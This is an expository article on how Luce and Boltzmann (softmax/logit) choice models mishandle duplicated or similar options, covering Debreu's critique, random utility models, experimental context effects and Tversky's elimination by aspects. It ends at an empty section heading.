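# Duplicate options and similarity in models of human choice

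## What happens when an option is duplicated in a Luce or Boltzmann model?

Models of choice estimate how likely a person is to pick each of several options. Economists use them to forecast demand, and transport planners use them to predict how people will travel to work. Researchers in robotics and machine learning often use the same models to infer what people want from what they choose. The most widely used model of this kind has the well-known defect of treating every option as separate, so listing one option twice changes the forecast for all the others, even when nobody cares about the difference between the two copies.

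The options available to the chooser, or the ones an analyst assumes to be available, form the choice set. Each option has a reward, a number for how good it is to the chooser (economists say utility). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option i has a positive value v(i), and that the probability of choosing i from a choice set C is its share of the total value:

P(i | C) = v(i) / Σ v(j), with the sum running over every option j in C.

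The Boltzmann model is Luce's rule with v(i) = exp(r(i)), where r(i) is the reward:

P(i | C) = exp(r(i)) / Σ exp(r(j)).

Machine-learning researchers call the Boltzmann model softmax, and economists call it multinomial logit. Many versions multiply the reward by a constant β, which measures how consistent the chooser is. At β = 0 the choice is purely random, and as β grows the chooser picks the best option more often.

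Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs*, show how to derive the Boltzmann model from limited mental capacity. The chooser maximises expected utility but cannot reduce the entropy of the choice, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, below some floor. The solution is the Boltzmann model, where 1/β is the rate at which the highest achievable expected utility falls as the floor rises.

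Now divide the probability of one option by the probability of another:

P(i | C) / P(j | C) = v(i) / v(j) = exp(r(i) − r(j)).

The sum cancels, so the odds between i and j are the same whatever else is on offer. This is Luce's choice axiom, and economists call it independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

The axiom also implies the formula. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) restates Luce's theorem that a chooser who gives every option some chance in every pair satisfies the axiom if and only if the exponential formula holds. To derive the formula from the axiom, let v(i) be the odds of choosing i against a fixed reference option. Constant odds then fix the ratio of any two probabilities in any choice set, and since the probabilities must sum to one, they must follow Luce's rule. Because the two are equivalent, nobody can keep the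 formula and give up the axiom. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) points out that a neural network that turns scores into probabilities with a softmax also satisfies the axiom.

Constant odds also make the model convenient, because an analyst can estimate the values from one choice set and reuse them in another. The statistician Rodríguez observes that whether this is safe depends very much on the nature of the choices.

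### The red bus and the blue bus

The standard problem case is a commuter's choice between a car and a bus. In the version Evans and Prokopenko work through, the commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a blue bus, and does each half the time. A red bus is then added. It differs from the blue bus only in colour, which the commuter does not care about, so the commuter is equally likely to take either bus.

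All three pairs now have even odds. Because the model keeps those odds constant in the full set, it must assign a probability of 1/3 each to the car, the blue bus and the red bus. The car's probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the total probability of taking a bus rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the second bus offers the commuter no advantage over the first. The plausible answer is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

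The model also gives implausible results when a duplicate is removed. If the shares start at the plausible values of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each of two identical buses, and one bus is withdrawn, the model keeps the odds of car against remaining bus at two to one. The car's share therefore rises to 2/3, which means a sixth of all trips would move from bus to car.

The general case needs one more line. Give the car reward r(car), and let there be m identical buses with reward r(bus) each. Then

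P(car) = 1 / (1 + m · exp(r(bus) − r(car))).

With equal rewards this is 1/(m + 1). As m grows the probability goes to zero, and it does so however much the commuter prefers driving. A strong preference only delays the fall:

| Identical buses | Car's share, commuter indifferent | Car's share, commuter prefers the car ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 25% | 77% |
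| 10 | 9% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |

In both columns the top row is the share that the car ought to keep all the way down.

Because m · exp(r(bus)) equals exp(r(bus) + ln m), a group of m copies acts like a single bus with a bonus of ln m added to its reward. Ten copies add about 2.3, just enough to cancel a ten-to-one preference for the car. If the model includes the consistency constant β, the bonus is ln m divided by β, so duplicates change the predictions most when choices are noisy. If a nearly consistent commuter definitely prefers the car, a few extra buses barely change the probability of choosing it, but in an exact tie that probability still falls to 1/(m + 1) at any β.

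Duplicating an option divides the probability of every other option by the same factor. If the duplicated option had probability p when listed once and is now listed m times, that factor is 1 + (m − 1)p. Duplicating a popular option therefore reduces the other probabilities more than duplicating a rarely chosen one.

Deriving the model from entropy does not avoid the duplication problem, because requiring a minimum entropy means requiring a minimum spread of probability across labels. Entropy rises when the probability of taking one bus is split between a blue bus and a red one, even though the commuter's behaviour is no less predictable in any way that matters.

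### Debreu's recordings

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection soon after Luce proposed the axiom, in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example used music instead of buses, and *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the passage. A listener chooses one of three recordings to hear. One is of the Debussy quartet, and the other two are of Beethoven's eighth symphony, played by the same orchestra under two different conductors, F and K.

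Debreu supposes that the listener picks Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, and picks each Beethoven over the other with probability 1/2. Luce's rule fits these numbers if Debussy has the value 3 and each Beethoven has the value 2. When all three are on offer, the rule gives Debussy a probability of 3/(3 + 2 + 2) = 3/7 and the two Beethovens 4/7 between them, so Debreu's arithmetic is right. Under the rule, the listener favours Debussy when there is one Beethoven recording to choose from and Beethoven when there are two, despite being indifferent between the two recordings. The bus example doesn't show this reversal because its odds are even.

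Kruis and colleagues write that one would expect probabilities of 3/5 for Debussy and 1/5 for each Beethoven. The odds of Debussy against conductor F would then rise from 3:2 to 3:1, which the axiom rules out. Debreu anticipated the reply that there were really only two options, Debussy and Beethoven, and that the modeller had listed them badly. He worried that enough redefinition would empty the axiom of content.

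Economists have since named this the duplicates problem. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, restate it with a yellow bus, a red bus and a train. The traveller is equally likely to choose either option in any pair, but takes the train more often than either bus when all three are available. The three economists note that no Luce rule can produce or even approximate this pattern. Under a Luce rule, even splits in pairs require all three options to have equal values, so each is chosen 1/3 of the time when all are available. If the splits are only nearly even, the values must be nearly equal and the shares stay close to 1/3.

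A second example has buses in three colours, each chosen over the train with probability 0.6 when only that bus and the train are offered. A traveller offered all four options would plausibly take each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4, so each bus is now less likely to be chosen than the train. Under Luce's rule, each bus would remain more likely to be chosen than the train. With values of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, the rule would give the train a probability of 2/11, or about 18%, less than half of its plausible share.

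### Random utility, and the assumption that fails

Random utility models explain why the commuter drives on Monday and takes the bus on Tuesday, which the probability formula used so far does not. In these models, the chooser always takes the option with the highest utility. The utility of option i is r(i) + ε(i), where the error ε(i) varies between choices or between people. The error stands for whatever the analyst cannot observe, such as the weather, a bad night's sleep or a heavy bag.

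According to Gul and colleagues, Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that every Luce rule can arise in this way. The errors that produce a Luce rule are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)), and the proof takes only a few steps. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) credits the result to Holman and Marley.

Suppose option i turns out to have utility u. A rival j falls below u with probability exp(−e^(r(j) − u)). Because the errors are independent, the chance that all the rivals fall below u is the product of these terms, and multiplying exponentials just adds up their exponents. Weight that product by the probability density of option i having utility u, which is e^(r(i) − u) · exp(−e^(r(i) − u)), and the result is

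e^(r(i) − u) · exp(−S · e^(−u)),

where S is the sum of exp(r(j)) over the whole choice set, option i included. Integrating over every possible u, with the substitution t = e^(−u), gives exp(r(i))/S. That is the Boltzmann model.

McFadden proved a converse in 1974, showing that independent errors of a common shape produce constant odds only if that shape is Gumbel. Rodríguez notes that the difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic distribution, so with two options the model becomes ordinary logistic regression.

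The multiplication is wrong for the buses because it treats random changes in the red bus's appeal as independent of changes in the blue bus's. On a morning when the blue bus appeals more than usual, because parking is scarce or the commuter wants to read, the red bus appeals more by the same amount. *ResLogit* (2019), a paper on choice models built with neural networks, explains that the model assumes independent errors when the real errors are correlated.

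With equal rewards and independent errors, all six rankings of car, blue bus and red bus are equally likely. One of them puts the red bus first, the car second and the blue bus last. A commuter with this ranking would drive if the blue bus were the only bus, but takes the red bus when it is added. This ranking accounts for the entire fall in the car's probability from 1/2 to 1/3. It makes no sense if the buses differ only in paint, because it places the car between two equivalent options. The logarithmic bonus also comes from the independent errors, since the best of m independent Gumbel draws is itself a Gumbel draw, shifted up by ln m.

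The equal shares come from the independence of the errors, not from the Gumbel distribution. The six rankings are equally likely for independent draws from any continuous distribution, so replacing the Gumbel with a normal distribution would still give 1/3 each. *Optimal Design for Probit Choice Models with Dependent Utilities* (2020) reports shares of .50, .25 and .25 for a bicycle and two buses from a multinomial probit model, which uses normally distributed errors. The improvement comes from allowing the errors of the two buses to depend on each other. In the extreme case the buses share a single error, so the second bus adds no extra chance of beating the bicycle, which keeps its half. Nested logit models also use correlated errors.

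All random utility models, whether or not the utilities are correlated, satisfy a weaker condition called regularity, which means that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The new option can replace the one that would otherwise have been best, but it cannot make a different existing option the best. Both answers to the bus problem satisfy regularity. In the Boltzmann answer, the car and the blue bus each fall from 1/2 to 1/3. In the plausible answer, the car stays at 1/2 and the blue bus falls to 1/4. Regularity therefore does not determine which existing options should lose probability when the red bus is added.

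People sometimes violate regularity. In an experiment by Simonson and Tversky that Kruis and colleagues describe, 36% of people chose a nice pen over six dollars, but 46% chose it when a less attractive pen was also available. This is a different problem from the one Debreu found, and correlated errors cannot account for it.

### Luce's condition and Arrow's

The label IIA causes a lot of confusion because economists also use it for two conditions due to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's voting condition, which does not involve choice probabilities, requires that a society's ranking of x against y depend only on how its members rank x against y.

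Arrow's condition on rational choice applies to one person's choices, and economists usually identify it with the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a person picks one or more options from a set, allowing for ties. If some options are then removed but at least one of the original picks remains, the person must choose exactly the original picks that are left.

In 1977, Luce called his choice axiom, which implies constant odds, a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's principle. Ray had written in 1973 that Luce's condition belonged in "a different category altogether". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later proved a connection between Luce's axiom and Arrow's condition on rational choice. Luce's axiom holds exactly when the options a person chooses with positive probability satisfy Arrow's condition and the person breaks ties among them consistently, so that the probabilities in a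 smaller set are the ones from the larger set, rescaled to sum to one.

They read this as support for Luce's view of the axiom as a standard of rationality in probabilistic choice. The commuter example suggests a more guarded reading. With shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, every option has some chance of being chosen in the full set, and both options have some chance in every pair, so Arrow's condition holds. The rescaling fails, however. If the red bus is removed and the remaining shares are rescaled, the car should have a share of (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, but the commuter still drives half the time. The bus example therefore counts only against the tie-breaking half of Luce's axiom, the part that does not come from Arrow. Kruis and colleagues class the behaviour of Debreu's listener as "irrational" choice, in inverted commas, and remark that it is intuitive, but by Arrow's standard it is not irrational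 at all.

### Why pairs alone cannot reveal the fault

Every contradiction so far has needed at least three options on the table at once. This is no accident of the examples. When the data consist only of choices between two options, what characterises Luce's model is a condition called the Product Rule, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, explain. Write p(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b. For any three options the rule requires

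p(a, b) · p(b, c) · p(c, a) = p(b, a) · p(c, b) · p(a, c).

In Luce's model, multiplying the pairwise choice probabilities around a triangle of three options must give the same product in either direction. For the car and the two buses, both products are 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8. For Debreu's recordings, one direction gives 3/5 · 1/2 · 2/5 and the other gives 2/5 · 1/2 · 3/5, and both equal 0.12. The commuter's and the listener's choices between pairs therefore fit Luce's model exactly.

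If a set of pairwise choice probabilities satisfies the Product Rule, it still does after an exact duplicate of any option is added. The chooser splits evenly between an option and its copy, and the copy does as well as the original against every other option. With these probabilities, the two sides of the Product Rule for an option, its copy and any third option contain the same factors in a different order.

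An analyst also cannot identify a duplicate from an even split. The commuter chooses the red bus over the blue bus with probability 1/2 because they are the same thing, and the car over the blue bus with probability 1/2 because two different things happen to be equally attractive. Only a choice among all three distinguishes these cases, so a model that fits every pair perfectly can still be badly wrong about a larger choice set.

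The error carries over into preferences inferred from behaviour. If commuters who are indifferent between car and bus drive half the time and take each of two identical buses a quarter of the time, an analyst using the Boltzmann model will conclude that they value the car above the bus by ln 2, or about 0.69 units of reward. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) finds the same assumption in methods for training language models on human preferences. In its example, "dog" and "cat" each have probability 1/2, but once "feline" is added, all three have probability 1/3.

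## Do people treat similar options as one?

Debreu's listener and the commuter with two buses are invented examples, and the shares that seem plausible in them are guesses about what real people would choose. Experimenters began testing these guesses in 1963, three years after Debreu's review, and the early results mostly support them. Later experiments found cases where adding an option makes a similar one more popular instead of drawing choices away from it.

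### The first three tests

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects* (1963) describes a person who takes tea over coffee more often than not and is offered a tray with one cup of tea and two cups of coffee. They thought this person could not now take coffee more often than tea. But Luce's rule implies that the person will do so whenever the probability of picking tea over a single cup of coffee is between 1/2 and 2/3, which is the same reversal as for Debreu's listener.

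The experiment used wagers instead of the drinks, on the assumption that a subject's preference between two wagers is probabilistic. It gave the first evidence of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes proportionally more choices from similar options than from dissimilar ones. Under Luce's rule, it would take the same proportion from each.

In 1971, David Rumelhart and James Greeno asked 234 undergraduates which of two celebrities they would rather interview for 15 minutes. The students judged every pairing of nine celebrities: three politicians (Charles de Gaulle, Lyndon Johnson and Harold Wilson), three film stars (Brigitte Bardot, Sophia Loren and Elizabeth Taylor) and three American sportsmen. Because differences in reward add up, Luce's rule implies that if students tend to choose a over b and b over c, they must choose a over c at least as often as they choose a over b,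 and at least as often as they choose b over c. Psychologists call this strong stochastic transitivity, and the students' choices violated it.

Carroll and De Soete (1991), in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, explain how similarity can cause such a violation. A traveller might be indifferent between holidays in Hawaii and Acapulco but always prefer Hawaii plus one dollar to Hawaii alone. If each holiday has a single reward and only differences in reward matter, the traveller must also always choose Hawaii plus a dollar over Acapulco. In reality, the dollar would barely affect that choice. Carroll and De Soete favour models in which the probability of choosing a over b depends on the difference in reward divided by how dissimilar the two options are. In these models, a tiny advantage decides the choice between near-duplicates but has almost no effect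 when the options are very different.

When fitted to the celebrity data, a model of this kind did better than a one-reward model with normally distributed errors. It also produced a map with the politicians, sportsmen and film stars in three separate corners, although it used only the students' preferences.

Pairwise data can therefore reveal near-duplicates, but not exact duplicates. Suppose the traveller picks the Hawaiian holiday with the extra dollar over the one without it 99% of the time, and is evenly split between either of them and Acapulco. The two products in the Product Rule are then 0.99 · 1/2 · 1/2 and 0.01 · 1/2 · 1/2, which the rule requires to be equal. The traveller treats the Hawaiian holidays as one option only when they compete with Acapulco, and reliably tells them apart when they are the only two on offer.

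The celebrity result may not show how individuals choose, because the analysis pooled all 234 students as if they were one person choosing repeatedly. Suppose half of a group strongly prefers Hawaii to Acapulco, the other half strongly prefers Acapulco, and everyone likes an extra dollar. Each person could follow Luce's rule exactly, and the pooled choices would still violate strong stochastic transitivity.

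Amos Tversky's 1972 tests avoided this by looking at each person separately. Using dot patterns, college applicants and gambles, he tested whether the odds between two options stayed the same, as Luce's rule predicts, when a third option similar to one of them was available. *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, Brown and colleagues, 2013) reports that all eight of Tversky's subjects showed the similarity effect with gambles, six did with applicants, and only three did with dot patterns.

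If each subject were equally likely to deviate in either direction, all eight would deviate in the predicted direction in about one of every 256 experiments, and six or more would do so in about 14%. By this count alone, the results for gambles are convincing, those for applicants are suggestive, and those for dots don't support the effect. The test is crude because it ignores how large each deviation was and how many choices each person made. Tversky later built a model, elimination by aspects, to account for the effect.

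### How much of the share moves

The failure with dots left open whether the similarity effect occurs only when people evaluate options, such as gambles, or also when they judge what they see. Trueblood and colleagues tested this by showing 62 students three black rectangles at a time and asking them to choose the one with the largest area. Each student completed 720 trials, including 180 with an obvious right answer to check attention. In the trials that tested the effect, two rectangles had nearly the same shape and the third had a different one, with no real difference in area. Students chose the third rectangle more often than the one in the similar pair it was competing with (p = .006), and 69% of them showed the effect.

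If people treated the two similar shapes as one option, and all three shapes were equally attractive, they would choose the odd one out half the time. Luce's rule predicts a third. In the charts by Trueblood and colleagues, the odd one out's average share is always below half, so people did not fully treat the similar shapes as one. The errors people make in judging the two similar shapes are probably only partly correlated. A person's bias about tall shapes affects their judgment of both tall rectangles, but they can also misjudge each one separately.

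Many recent experiments can't measure this shortfall because they never offer X and Y alone. They compare two sets of three, one with a third option close to X and one with a third option close to Y. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022) point out in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* that this design has the advantage of keeping the number of options constant. However, it doesn't measure the original share that the unlike option was supposed to keep. Descriptions of the similarity effect often say that the unlike option "gains" from the newcomer, but the gain is relative to its rival, and its share may be no larger than it would be if X and Y were offered alone.

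### When a similar option helps

In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy, an option that resembles A but is clearly worse, raises the share of A. This effect violates regularity. According to Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Luce had observed before then that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that no data had violated.

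An experiment with olive oil makes the violation easy to see. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022) showed nearly 1,500 people a photograph of bottles and asked which they would buy. Big bottles cost more than small ones. When the choice was between a full big bottle and a full small one, 42.5% chose the big one. When other participants also saw a second big bottle, at the same price but with less oil, 69.9% chose the full big one. Adding a part-filled small bottle instead raised the share who chose the full small one from 57.5% to 80.1%.

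These percentages leave out the 24 people who chose a part-filled bottle. Even if all 24 had been in the group that saw two big bottles, the full one's share would still have been about 67%, so the exclusion can't explain the violation. No random utility model can explain it either. If people had merged the two big bottles into one option, adding the part-filled one would have had no effect.

The compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson reported in 1989, also depends on which other options are available. Katsimpokis and colleagues illustrate it with cars. Car A costs $25,000 and gets 35 miles to the gallon, and car B costs $20,000 and gets 30. Adding a third car that costs $30,000 and gets 40 makes A the middle option, and A gains relative to B. If the third car instead costs $15,000 and gets 25, B is the middle option and gains relative to A. The $30,000 car is much closer to A than to B,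 so the similarity effect alone would suggest that adding it makes A lose ground to B.

*A Conditional Probability Hierarchy for Stochastic Choice* (2026) sorts these effects by whether they break regularity, and adds a fourth, the repulsion effect, in which an inferior option makes people less likely to choose a better one that resembles it. In its example, adding a spoiled clementine to a choice between candy and an orange puts people off the orange, so they choose the candy more often than they did without the clementine.

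| The new option | What happens to A, the option nearest to it | Does the effect break regularity? |
|---|---|---|
| As good as A and much like it | Loses more than B does (similarity) | It need not |
| Like A but plainly worse | Gains (attraction) | Yes |
| More extreme than A, so that A is now in the middle | Gains relative to B (compromise) | It need not |
| Like A but worse, and off-putting | Loses to B (repulsion) | Yes |

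*Multi-Attribute Decision by Sampling* (Ronayne and Brown, 2016) offers one account of why resemblance hurts in the first row and helps in the second. Ronayne and Brown suppose that a buyer thinks of a few other products, influenced by what is on offer, and gives each option a point for every product it beats on both price and quality. Two similar and equally good options beat the same products and share those points, so each does worse against the dissimilar option. A decoy, however, gives a point to the option that beats it, and also makes the buyer think of more products that this option would beat. The middle option in a compromise set does well because the products that come to mind cluster where it can beat them.

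In a test with 1,200 online participants, showing people a selection of products changed their later choices as the account predicts, and significantly changed the size of two of the three effects. Ronayne and Brown claim only that their mechanism is enough to produce the effects, and more complicated accounts may fit as well. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) derives context effects from a related idea, that some options are harder to compare than others.

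Both accounts suggest, roughly, that similar options take share from each other when neither is clearly better. If one is clearly better, the easy comparison gives people a reason to choose it.

### Numbers, pictures and layout

If that is right, the attraction effect should depend on whether people can see that the decoy is worse, and it seems to. The effect is large when the options are presented as rows of numbers, such as prices and quality ratings, but experimenters have rarely found it with photographs or real objects.

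Brendl and colleagues suspected that the result depends on whether people can see the pictured attributes as quantities. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but they can't rank a green bottle and a red one by amount of colour. With attributes that people can see as quantities, such as the amount of olive oil or the distance to a seat in an auditorium, they found attraction effects across experiments with 4,602 adults and 237 people of college age. The olive-oil effect remained when they added price tags and when they moved the decoy away from the bottle it resembled. With attributes such as colour and shape, in experiments with 6,005 adults, they found repulsion effects instead.

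Their possible explanation for the reversal involves a white shirt and two blue ones, one of which has a flaw. The buyer may group the blue shirts together as "the blue ones" and count the flaw in one against both. This is probably the most literal case of treating similar options as one, and it hurts the good blue shirt more than an even split of choices would.

Trueblood and colleagues found an attraction effect with three rectangles in a row, but later experimenters who arranged them in a triangle found the reverse. Rath and colleagues think rectangles are a poor test because the decoy may look inferior to both of the other options, not just the target. Suppose the target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. Someone who compares widths and heights separately will see that the decoy is as wide as the target but shorter,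 and that it is wider than the competitor. Someone who judges area, as the task asks, will compare areas of 50, 50 and 40, and the decoy is equally inferior to both.

To check this, they had 67 students compare the shapes in pairs. With rectangles, the decoy's disadvantage was only slightly greater against the target than against the competitor. With star shapes designed for the purpose, the difference was large. The stars then produced an attraction effect in the triangular arrangement, while the rectangles produced no effect in either direction. The pairwise test measures the decoy's inferiority separately from the effect that inferiority is meant to explain, so it is better evidence than an after-the-fact complaint that the decoys were badly chosen.

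The layout of the information also affects people's choices. Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen explain variation in all three effects by the comparisons that a display encourages. A table that lines up price with price and quality with quality encourages people to compare one attribute at a time, which makes a dominated decoy easy to spot. A display that describes each option in its own block encourages people to judge each option as a whole. On their account, the same three options can produce an attraction effect in one layout and a similarity effect in the other, so a result showing only one of these effects may be due as much to the display as to the people.

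### How well the effects hold up

Some of the published evidence rests on a faulty measure. Researchers often pool choices from two sets and compute how often people picked the option that the effect should favour. Katsimpokis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a participant who picks the favoured option 30 times and its rival 20 times in one set, and 10 times and 15 times in the other. The rates are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, so there is no effect. But pooling the counts gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, which looks like a small effect. Pooling can also hide a real effect. When the team reanalysed five published experiments that had tested all three effects on the same people, part of the evidence changed.

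The attraction effect has the widest support but the most conspicuous failures. Experimenters have reported it in honeybees, hummingbirds and even slime moulds. Yet Rath and colleagues describe a careful test with films as the options that found an effect of exactly zero, even though it met all the conditions that Huber and other defenders of the effect had laid down. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) also reports no effect, in choices among three-prize lotteries. Only one subject in each of the two relevant groups chose the inferior lottery, so people had little trouble avoiding it. The paper conjectures that having three prizes made it harder to notice which other lottery was better than the inferior one. With other gambles, *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* (2022) did find an attraction effect, and a weaker compromise effect.

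The compromise effect seems to be real but easily changed by circumstances. In the rectangle experiments it was borderline significant (p = .054), although 66% of the students showed it. *Swipe now, regret later* (2025) found a larger compromise effect when people paid in cash than when they paid by credit card. *Giving more detailed information about health insurance* (2023) found that more detail about the plans made people in Toronto and Paris more likely to choose the middle level of cover. The insurance result is weaker evidence because the experimenters varied how the options were described, whereas a true compromise effect comes from changing the options themselves.

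Recent work has paid less attention to the similarity effect, which bears most directly on duplicates. The main weakness in the evidence for it is the pooling problem from the celebrity study. Katsimpokis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that context effects can appear in a group even when no type of person within it shows them. For example, if half of all commuters always drive and the other half take whichever bus comes first, the totals are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, exactly as if everyone treated the buses as one option. The difference may not matter to a transport planner, but it matters to anyone trying to infer what a particular commuter wants, because no commuter in this group is indifferent between driving and taking the bus. The experiments that tested for the effect within individuals, Tversky's gambles and the rectangles, are therefore better evidence than larger studies that report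 only totals.

### How far the claim holds

People do treat similar options as one to some extent when the options are about equally good and none is obviously better. The Boltzmann model then gives the dissimilar option too little probability. But full merging seems to be the upper limit, so a correction that always merges similar options fully would probably give the dissimilar option too much. People don't treat two similar options as one when one is clearly better than the other, and correcting for similarity in that case can make the predictions worse. In the olive-oil experiment, the predicted share of the full big bottle needed to rise after a similar bottle was added, but any discount for similarity would have lowered it.

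These experiments also used near-duplicates, which people can tell apart, so the results are indirect evidence about exact duplicates. Still, the case for an even split is strongest for exact duplicates, because neither copy can be better and the reasons for an attraction or compromise effect disappear.

How similar two options seem can also depend on the other options in the set. *Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment in which Tversky asked people to sort four countries into two pairs. When the countries were Israel, Syria, Iran and England, 72% paired Israel with England. When France replaced Syria, only 16% did. A fixed measure of the distance between two options would not capture this shift.

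## How does elimination by aspects explain the effect of similarity?

When a second bus is added, Luce's rule gives the car a third of the trips, while treating the two buses as one option gives it half. People's choices seem to fall in between. *Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) proposed a model in which the car's share can be anywhere from a third to a half, depending on how much the two buses have in common.

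Tversky treats an option as a bundle of aspects, features that it either has or lacks. Batley and Daly (2006), in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models*, repeat his examples of fried rice on a menu and an automatic gearbox in a car. A continuous attribute like price has to be expressed as one or more thresholds, such as "costs less than $20,000". Each aspect has a positive weight that measures how much it matters to the chooser.

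The chooser draws an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and drops every option that lacks it. The chooser then draws again from the aspects that still distinguish the surviving options, and continues until one option is left. As a formula:

P(i | C) = Σ w(a) · P(i | C(a)) / Σ w(b)

The upper sum runs over the aspects a of option i, and the lower sum over the aspects b of all the options in C. Both sums leave out any aspect that every option in C has, since it can't eliminate anything. C(a) is the set of options in C that have aspect a. The formula is recursive, because each P(i | C(a)) comes from applying the same formula to a smaller set. The probability is 1 when i is the only option left.

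Tversky thought of each sequence of aspects as a state of mind that leads to a definite choice. People are in different states of mind on different occasions, so their choices can vary even though they need not select aspects at random. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, made this idea precise. In their model, each aspect has a utility made up of a fixed part and an independent Gumbel error. The chooser ranks the aspects by utility and works down the ranking, eliminating options along the way, which gives exactly Tversky's probabilities. Because the errors belong to aspects, rather than to options as in the Boltzmann model, two buses gain and lose appeal together to the extent that they share aspects.

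### From duplicates to distinct options

Suppose the car has a single aspect of weight 1. The two buses share the aspect "bus", with weight 1 − c, and each has its own colour, with weight c. Each bus then has a total weight of 1, so the commuter is indifferent between the car and either bus, whatever the value of c.

When all three are available, the weights add up to 1 + (1 − c) + 2c = 2 + c. The commuter drives only if the first draw is the car's aspect. If the first draw is "bus", the car drops out and the next draw, between the two colours, decides which bus to take. If the first draw is a colour, the bus in that colour wins immediately. Therefore

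P(car) = 1 / (2 + c),

and the buses divide the rest equally.

| Weight of each colour (c) | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 48% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |

In the bottom row the buses have no aspects in common, and the choice probabilities are the ones that Luce's rule gives. The same is true whenever no two options share an aspect, because the first draw then leaves only one option, and the probability that a given option is left is its share of the total weight. Luce's rule is therefore the special case of elimination by aspects in which no aspects are shared.

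Kohli and Jedidi show that the same reasoning applies to Debreu's recordings. Suppose Debussy has weight 3, the symphony 2 − c, and each conductor c. The listener then picks Debussy with probability 3/(5 + c). This is close to the plausible 3/5 when the conductors hardly matter (c near 0), and falls to Luce's 3/7 when the two Beethoven recordings have nothing in common (c = 2).

When the buses are exact duplicates (c = 0), they have identical aspects, so no draw can separate them and the procedure never ends. Kohli and Jedidi exclude this case by assumption, while Batley and Daly treat options with the same aspects as indistinguishable. Either way, the car is still chosen half the time, but splitting the other half evenly between the buses requires an extra rule. Shrinking the colour weights towards zero doesn't guarantee an even split, because if red always has twice the weight of blue,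 the red bus takes two thirds of the bus trips however small both weights are.

Small weights can also add up. With m buses, each in its own colour, the car's share is 1/(2 + (m − 1)c). If c is 0.01, ten buses reduce the car's share only to 48%, but a hundred reduce it to 33%. This is far better than the 1% under Luce's rule, but the share still goes to zero as buses are added. That may be reasonable if the commuter really cares slightly about every colour, since a large enough range of colours would then be an attraction in itself, but it is a mistake if the analyst gave the colours some weight only to make the procedure work.

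### Choices between two options

With only two options, the aspects they share drop out, and the formula becomes

P(i over j) = w(i only) / (w(i only) + w(j only)),

where w(i only) is the total weight of the aspects that i has and j lacks.

Elimination by aspects explains why an extra dollar settles the traveller's choice between two Hawaiian holidays but barely affects the choice between Hawaii and Acapulco. The dollar is the only aspect that distinguishes the Hawaiian holidays, so the traveller always picks the one with the dollar, however small the dollar's weight. When the choice is between Hawaii and Acapulco, the other aspects that distinguish them have much larger weights. If the plain Hawaiian holiday and Acapulco both weigh 1 and share no aspects, and the dollar weighs 0.02, the traveller picks Hawaii with the dollar over Acapulco with probability 1.02/2.02, or about 50.5%.

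The traveller's choices between pairs show that the Hawaiian holidays overlap, but the commuter's don't show whether the buses do, because every row of the bus table has an even split in all three pairs.

We can learn about overlap from pairwise choices when they violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose someone picks i over j with probability 0.6 and j over k with probability 0.8. For the probability of picking i over k, strong transitivity requires at least 0.8, moderate transitivity more than 0.6, and weak transitivity at least 0.5. Elimination by aspects implies moderate transitivity but not strong. *Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, proves that pairwise choices satisfy moderate transitivity exactly when they fit the kind of model Carroll and De Soete favour, in which the difference in reward is divided by a distance between the options. In Tversky's model, that distance is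 the total weight of the aspects the two options don't share.

The data that He and Natenzon collect fit the moderate condition well. In an experiment Tversky and Russo reported in 1969, prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. They picked a slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time against one of similar shape, but only 67% against one of a different shape, although the two smaller rectangles had the same area. Female túngara frogs showed a similar pattern when choosing between recorded mating calls. They preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in only 69%. Strong transitivity would require them to prefer B to C in at least 84%.

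Moderate transitivity can fail when the data combine choices from different people. He and Natenzon give the example of a population divided equally between the rankings i-j-k, j-k-i and k-i-j. Two thirds of the population prefer i to j, two thirds j to k, and two thirds k to i. Each person's preferences are consistent, and a random utility model can represent the population, but elimination by aspects with a single set of weights can't represent it.

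### Limits on the share of an existing option

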